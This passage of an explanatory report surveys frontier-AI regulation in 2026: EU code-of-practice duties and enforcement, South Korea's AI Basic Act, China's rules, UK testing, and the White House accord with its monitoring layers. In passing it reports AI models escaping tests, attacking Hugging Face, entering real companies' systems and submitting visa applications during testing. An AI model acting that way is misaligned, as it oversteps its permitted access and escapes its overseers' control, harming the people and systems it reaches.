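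Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the Act's duties either way. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets them. A company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate.

Breaking the code is therefore not an offence in itself. The Commission would have to show that the company had failed one of the Act's duties, and the broken commitment would be evidence. Signing still has practical advantages. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

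The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### From the framework to the model report

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework, much as the Seoul commitments required. The framework must define tiers of risk, state which safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. It must also state whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to go ahead. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.

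Next, the company identifies the model's risks. Every signatory has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A speaker in FAR.AI's *The EU Code of Practice* describes these as non-negotiable. The company must also search for other systemic risks and work out scenarios for how each could lead to harm. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, then signed the code, which covers large-scale manipulation.

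The company then analyses each risk by testing the model, estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, and continuing to collect evidence after release. It compares the results with its risk tiers, leaving a margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists this rule alongside the companies' own frameworks in *Indicator Risk Governance*, writing that signatories must base "go/no-go decisions" on whether they find the systemic risks acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and may have to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model.

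The commitments on safeguards come after this decision. They include protecting the weights of unreleased models against outside criminals and the company's own staff. Weight security was the area where researchers had found the least public evidence that companies kept their White House promises.

Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes its tests and safeguards. The report may arrive up to 15 working days late if the company has sent an interim version and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The AI Office may object, but the company does not need a license or have to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

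Independent evaluators must also test the model. This goes beyond the Act, which does not require outside evaluation, and beyond the laws of California and New York. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents the rule as an answer to long-standing concerns about companies evaluating their own models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already undergone it, or if the company searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Frontier developers release new versions every few months, so the first exception could cover many of them, and the second weakens the rule most where qualified evaluators are scarce.

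The remaining commitments assign responsibility for risk within the company and set deadlines for reporting serious incidents:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

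Under the code, the theft of model weights is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, unlike under California's law. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove commercially sensitive information.

### Who signed and who refused

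Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories, and Microsoft and IBM also signed. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list in August 2025. Google signed with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the Act and the code risked slowing Europe's development and use of AI, citing delays to approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

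Mistral had no public safety framework in mid-2026, a year after the code came out. It may have sent one to the AI Office without publishing it, but outsiders cannot tell because the duty to publish is much weaker than the duty to report.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

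Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The complaint that it goes beyond the Act has some basis where the code requires outside evaluation, although a company can avoid that requirement by not signing. Legal uncertainty is harder to accept as a reason for refusing, because a company that doesn't sign has even less certainty about which alternatives the Commission will consider adequate.

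### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

| Power | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Demand information (Article 91) | Technical documents, test results and model reports |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Testing by the AI Office or experts it appoints, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code |
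| Request measures (Article 93) | Compliance with the Act, safeguards against a serious risk, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures from a company, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores the request. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

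Under the same article, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting measures. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their conduct. Anthropic could drop its voluntary promise to pause by publishing a new policy, but it could not drop a commitment that the Commission had made binding in the same way.

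Tamarack, the invented developer with $3 billion in revenue, cut its promised outside testing from three weeks to one. In California, it risked a penalty of $1 million per violation. In the EU, it could face a fine of up to $90 million, and the AI Office could demand its test records, examine the model and ask Tamarack to withdraw it. But the Commission's case would be harder to prove. California's attorney general would only need to show that Tamarack departed from its published framework. Because Tamarack chose the three-week period itself, the Commission would need to show that one week was too short to meet the Act's duty to evaluate the model properly.

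### What the AI Office has done so far

On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for its investigations, including how it would get access to models, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the duties in Article 55.

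Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said some providers had not received the requests because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The topics included security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

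Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. However, OpenAI did not necessarily miss a deadline. The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack a day after making the connection.

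The Commission toughened its language in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

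By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Unlike a pledge, a law can give a regulator the power to demand what a company's voluntary answer leaves out.

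On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not announced a fine or ordered a company to withdraw a model.

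Four months is not long by the Commission's standards. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, but took about two years to impose its first fine under the law. Frontier developers replace their models several times in two years, so a fine that slow would usually concern a model few people still used.

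### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on an exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers told Euronews that this exempts the summer's incidents because they happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first real test of the Act's enforcement powers.

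The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. That word would have little purpose if the obligation began only at release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exemption fits OpenAI's research prototype better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol. The prototype was never meant for release, while GPT-5.6 Sol was the company's flagship and may be hard to describe as mere research. The Commission's guidance also counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells. Running a hacking test probably does not meet that description, but using an unreleased model to write a product's code might.

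OpenAI could also object on timing, because its models attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding.

If the exemption covers internal tests, the EU's rules have the same gap as the companies' safety frameworks. The problem also extends beyond two companies. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cyber test.

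### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept the duties for general-purpose models, the 10²⁵ threshold, and the European Commission's power to restrict or recall models. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is built into a product that other EU laws regulate, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

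The amendment affected frontier developers indirectly by making the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot, as well as AI systems within the largest online platforms. The office therefore has more to supervise as it begins to enforce the rules on systemic risk.

### Are the criteria too vague?

The code lets each company define the most important word, "acceptable". A cautious developer and a reckless one could each write criteria, meet them and release equally dangerous models. The chapter's chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but considered it the best framework of its kind.

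Their defenders can reply that a fixed limit would soon be out of date, and that nobody yet knows how to state the risk of a biological attack as a reliable number. The code also requires companies to use measurable tiers and justify them, and a regulator can reject the justification, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments. This reply depends on the regulator being willing to use that power. Until the Commission rejects a company's criteria or a court rules on them, developers will have only their own interpretation and the AI Office's private comments to go by.

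### Does the AI Office have enough experts?

The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small team may struggle to check a long model report from every major developer, let alone repeat the tests.

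The Commission can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it to systemic risks and help with evaluations. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which companies lost control of models. Several members, including Bengio and Samwald, also helped lead the drafting of the code, so the panel knows the text well but may be slow to find fault with it. Most members have other jobs, and Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models.

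The law also puts much of the work on the companies. They have to test their models, pay for outside evaluation and explain their decisions, so the AI Office can concentrate on the weakest answers. But if its staff cannot recognise a weak answer, a company with good procedures on paper could pass, as in the chemical industry's audits.

### Will Europeans get new models later?

A developer might delay a European release while it prepares the paperwork, or skip Europe. Meta's licences for its Llama 4 models barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that handle images. In 2024 Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for a similar restriction, although that dispute was mainly about data protection.

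The code's safety chapter should cause little delay by itself. It has no approval stage, the full model report can come three weeks after release, and a frontier developer would do most of the testing anyway. The AI Office also promised in the first year to work with signatories so that their models could reach the market without delay. The clearest interruption of 2026 was the US order in June that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

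The EU has less power over models that companies never offer there, because the AI Act's powers depend on a model being sold in the EU. A developer that keeps its most dangerous model off the EU market may have no obligations to the AI Office, even if attackers later use that model against European hospitals. Agence Europe reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency got the chance to use Mythos because Anthropic offered it access.

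### Did the companies write their own rules?

Many of the code's measures resemble what leading developers already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' own documents that match measures in the safety section of the code's third draft. Critics can object that a standard copied from the companies will also miss what they overlook, and that the largest developers can meet it more cheaply than their competitors.

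But existing practice had the advantage of having been tried. The matching passages also came from different companies, and no single developer did everything in the draft. A signatory has to meet the whole list, including measures that previously only other companies had taken. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard and suggested that it might indicate what other countries will come to expect of frontier developers.

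The code also includes versions of two requirements that New York dropped from its bill: outside evaluation and a limit on releasing models whose risk is too high. Both give companies considerable discretion.

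## South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea, like the EU, has a general AI law, but its largest fine is about $20,000 and the government has suspended it. China makes companies register public chatbots before launch, mainly to control their content. For catastrophic risks, it relies on guidance and promises. The United Kingdom tests frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

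### South Korea's safety duties

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32, on the safety of very large systems, is the part closest to the laws in California and the EU. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout such a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

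These duties start at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Under the government's decree, they apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and poses risks that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry believed that no model in the world yet met all the conditions, so the safety duties may not have applied to anyone.

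Far more companies have to consider the rules on "high-impact" AI, which cover uses such as hiring, lending, health care and the supply of energy and drinking water. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo explains the test in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026). Before offering a product, a company must check whether the AI works in one of the listed areas and strongly affects the outcome. The rules would probably cover software that ranks job applicants but not software that corrects spelling in their applications. A manager's signature on the final decision may not help the company if the manager simply copies the ranking.

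The company decides for itself whether its AI is high-impact and can ask the ministry to confirm this in difficult cases. If the AI is high-impact, the company must have a plan for managing risks and protecting users, be able to explain the main criteria behind a result, and publish contact details for the person who supervises the system.

### Fines, and a first year without them

The maximum fine is 30 million won, according to the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. Tamarack, the invented developer with $3 billion in annual revenue, would earn that much in under four minutes. The Act sets no direct fine for breaching the safety duties in Article 32. Its fines apply to companies that fail to tell users about AI, large foreign companies that fail to appoint a representative in South Korea, and companies that disobey a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. If Tamarack neglected its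 safety duties, the ministry would first have to investigate and issue an order, and could fine the company only if it disobeyed that order.

The government has suspended both investigations and fines for at least the first year, until January 2027. The duties still apply, as Lee points out, but no official is checking whether companies meet them. Employers want a longer suspension because the ministry has not settled some of the detailed standards.

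Companies have spent much of the first year trying to understand what the law means. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by September, 212 of them about the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output. Small companies may find this hardest. In a survey presented in January, only 2% of 101 startups had drawn up a plan and begun to prepare.

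One gap concerns companies that build AI for their own use, because the Act applies to businesses that "provide" AI. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that a bank could build its own system to assess loan applications and then argue that it provides loans, not AI. On that reading, the bank might not have to tell applicants about the system, so they would not know to challenge the result. Kang asked for clearer wording, 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, but did not say that courts would accept the bank's argument. At the same event, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, said that the Act does too little to divide responsibility between developer and operator when an AI agent causes damage, or to help victims get compensation.

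Amazon's cloud business, which the law affects, called South Korea's AI Basic Act a useful reference for other countries. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) connects that praise with South Korea's choice to begin with guidance instead of punishment. The EU also gave companies a first year without enforcement, but after that year its regulator could impose far larger fines than South Korea's ministry will.

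Some lawmakers want the Act to do more about severe risks. The business newspaper Edaily reports that the first amendments, in force since 21 July, mostly concern other matters, such as encouraging public bodies to consider AI products. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August, including one that would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for dangerous models. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.

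In August the South Korean government also announced national AI ethics principles, with three core values and seven guidelines. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* that experts described them as a declaration of values without legal force or specific standards. The government plans to follow them with checklists for each sector that organisations will complete themselves.

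### What China makes compulsory

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research and internal use. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. Neither California nor the EU requires frontier developers to get official approval before launch.

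China's assessment is mostly about content. The Interim Measures require output to reflect "core socialist values" and prohibit, for example, calls to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical document turned these rules into tests for 31 risks, including banned political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

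These standards are much more exact than any in the American or European rules on frontier models, which shows that a government can write measurable tests when it knows what output it wants to prevent. The same document advised companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for those dangers.

Since September 2025, China has also required providers to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people and to embed a hidden label in the file's metadata. Watermarking was voluntary under the White House commitments.

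China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks and closer safety supervision. The provision sets a direction for the state but no thresholds or required tests for developers. The information ministry has also proposed rules to prevent people from becoming emotionally dependent on humanoid robots, according to The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper.

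### What China leaves to promises

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and expanded in September 2025, addresses catastrophic risks, including loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. It recommends safeguards but sets no penalty for companies that disregard them. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed voluntary framework, with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

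In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, become more transparent and study frontier risks. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these did not include a promise to hold back a model whose risks the company could not reduce.

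Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI never published the safety frameworks they had promised under the Seoul commitments. This is the clearest evidence on whether Chinese developers keep such promises, but it covers only three companies and only public documents. A developer could have given the internet regulator test results that outsiders will never see, although the regulator's tests would reveal more about a model's political content than about its ability to help someone make a weapon.

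The emphasis on public services also leaves a gap abroad, because a foreign attacker can run a Chinese open-weight model without using any service that the Cyberspace Administration has registered.

### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

The British government has tested frontier models since 2023 through AISI, which gets access by agreement with developers. AISI can tell a developer what it found and publish its results, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, but it cannot demand access to a model, order a fix or delay a release. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, its government had not introduced a bill to do so.

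In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law that an independent regulator would enforce. OpenAI supported giving the rules more weight, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*.

AISI then gave the government a strong reason to act. In a letter dated 29 November, its leaders told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

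Burnham responded the next day with a plan for an international agreement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its leaders to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
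- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI is to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. For now, he has "asked" companies to be transparent and is offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so developers can still refuse.

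Burnham's government puts this agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a practical case for that order. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, and even London-based Google DeepMind has an American owner. A British law could make some companies delay releases in Britain without changing how they train models elsewhere. It could also damage the cooperation that AISI's testing depends on.

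The argument against waiting for the Compact is that it may produce no duties. The G20 works by consensus, and its leaders' declarations do not bind companies. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, and each could insist on weaker wording. Even if the leaders agreed in November 2027, Britain would have to pass a law to make the promises enforceable at home. The EU already has rules on incident reports and independent evaluation, so the Compact would add most in countries that have neither.

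Britain is willing to legislate about the damage AI can do. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and IT contractors, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Burnham linked this work to a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Investigators were still examining the attack, but he thought AI tools had probably enabled it. Under the bill, a hospital attacked with the help of a frontier model would have to report the attack, but British law would not require the model's developer to report that its safeguards had failed.

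### The Dumfries House Principles

Four days after Burnham's announcement, Britain produced another set of promises. King Charles had invited AI leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed a text in confidential talks with participants. Ditchley published the text, a set of ten principles, on 4 December, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace.

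The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) lists all ten principles. Several concern safety: "prudence at the frontier is common sense", power over AI should not be unaccountable, and AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Others are that AI is an essential engine of progress, that it should serve people and the environment, and that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. The last two are that AI can and should expand fulfilling work and education.

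The most important principle for severe risks is that human accountability "must hold where stakes are ultimate". This wording is weaker than a demand that people always stay in control, which is how ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) presents it. A company can name an executive who will answer for a model and still be unable to stop that model once it has escaped from a test.

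None of the ten Dumfries House Principles sets a capability threshold, a required test or a deadline, or specifies when a company should hold back a model. Researchers could score companies on the White House commitments, but it is hard to see how they would score "prudence". This lack of detail was partly deliberate. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) explains that the aim was to offer values and limits against which people could judge their choices, not to design a regulatory system.

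It is unclear which companies agreed to the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed, and adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Ditchley names companies whose people contributed, but no signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, writes that the principles have neither a list of signatories nor a means of enforcement. Anyone accusing a company of breaking the principles would first have to establish that it had agreed to them.

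John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text and said that engineers now had to put it into practice, including by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Stuart Russell, who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, said that companies could not continue as if they alone decided what happens, and that governments should listen to the developers' own warnings.

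### Laws and pledges side by side

| | South Korea | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Parliament and the science ministry | Regulators for public services; companies and advisory bodies for severe risks | Companies |
| Who checks? | The ministry, once it resumes investigations | The internet regulator for public services | AISI, if the developer agrees |
| What follows a breach? | A fine of up to 30 million won, suspended until 2027 | Orders to correct or suspend a service, and penalties under other laws | No penalty under any AI-specific law |
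| Can anyone stop a release? | The ministry can order a company to stop a violation | The regulator can refuse to register a public service | No |

Countries with AI laws do not always examine frontier models more closely than countries without them. In 2026 the UK's AISI ran simulated cyberattacks with some of the most capable models in the world, while South Korea's ministry had suspended its investigations. Of the three countries, China controls model releases most firmly, but a chatbot could pass its content tests and still be dangerously good at hacking.

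More governments are turning to law. Australia has begun work on legislation that would require risk assessments and incident reports, and New York has started registering companies before its act takes effect, according to ZDNet Korea. Companies and governments are also still making pledges, and the same companies are often involved in both the pledges and the legal measures. When representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic attended the reception at Buckingham Palace, both companies already faced possible investigations by the European Commission.

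## The 2026 White House accord on frontier AI

The US government, like the British one, reviews frontier models before release only if the developer agrees. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, President Trump set the terms in an executive order on 2 June 2026, twelve days after declining to sign an earlier version. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House promised to work with AI companies and "not stifle them".

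The review concerns models' hacking abilities. Federal agencies must build a classified set of benchmarks for these abilities and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A developer may ask officials whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, much as Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait more than 30 days. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access.

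Agencies had until 1 August to design this framework, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) adds that the order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the draft and the final order forbid this. The section on frontier models authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the government also gets no authority to approve or block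 a launch.

### Can a developer decline the review?

Under the order's text, a developer can decline without penalty. The clause on licensing limits only what officials can claim to do under that section of the order, and they keep any powers they have under other laws. Later in June, before the framework was due, the government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off.

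Some observers say the review amounts to government approval, and the June episode is their best evidence. A developer that declines a review now knows that officials can restrict its model afterwards, which makes declining riskier than the order suggests. But a single intervention against one company, after a release, does not show that officials expect every developer to wait for their consent. The White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting AI model oversight (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

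The benchmarks are classified, so outsiders cannot see where the threshold lies and would struggle to find out which companies had refused a review or what officials had asked of those that agreed.

Companies sometimes volunteer information anyway. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on cryptography that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. No rule on frontier models obviously required them to, though both companies were under several investigations at the time and had good reason to keep officials informed.

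### What the six companies signed

Trump published the accord of 29 September as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, though later reports list SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

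The text takes up one page, with the signatures on a second. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
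- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Banks organise risk management in a similar way. The staff who take risks run the first checks, a separate team examines those checks, and auditors who answer to the board examine both. This structure is suited to failures like the one at OpenAI before the accord, when warnings did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. A team assigned to check which tests the monitors covered might have found the gap before Hugging Face did. Most of the safety frameworks published by 2025 made no provision for internal audit, a known weakness that this structure also addresses.

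Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". Amodei, a signatory, told reporters that it was only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who also signed, used the same words. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump who was not a signatory, treated the matter as largely settled and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text is consistent with both views. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and the companies committed to them whether or not that happens.

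### The task force and its deadlines

Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names its heads as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Clayton chairs the task force, and the FTC's Andrew Ferguson is one of three vice chairs.

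The task force first told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately. It was responding to an incident at Anthropic in which a model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned that late notification "will not be tolerated", but announced no penalty. When the task force formally met on 15 October, it discussed no new laws or rules.

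That meeting started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the President's science advisers for a report on cyber risks, biological risks and the control of models. Another vice chair, Emil Michael of the defence department, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

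The accord itself had no dates. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the task force on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, with roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
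| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that its controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

These dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, just as the Midas Project could count safety frameworks after the Paris summit. But a company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord doesn't set a date for the auditor to finish. It also sets no date for putting the safeguards fully into practice, and it does not yet define the "critical areas" that the controls should watch. The White House wrote that companies "will aim" to meet the commitments, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six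 Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

Faisal also reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association. In 2025 the forum's members included Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord. Nvidia and xAI signed it but were not members that year.

### How the accord differs from the 2023 commitments

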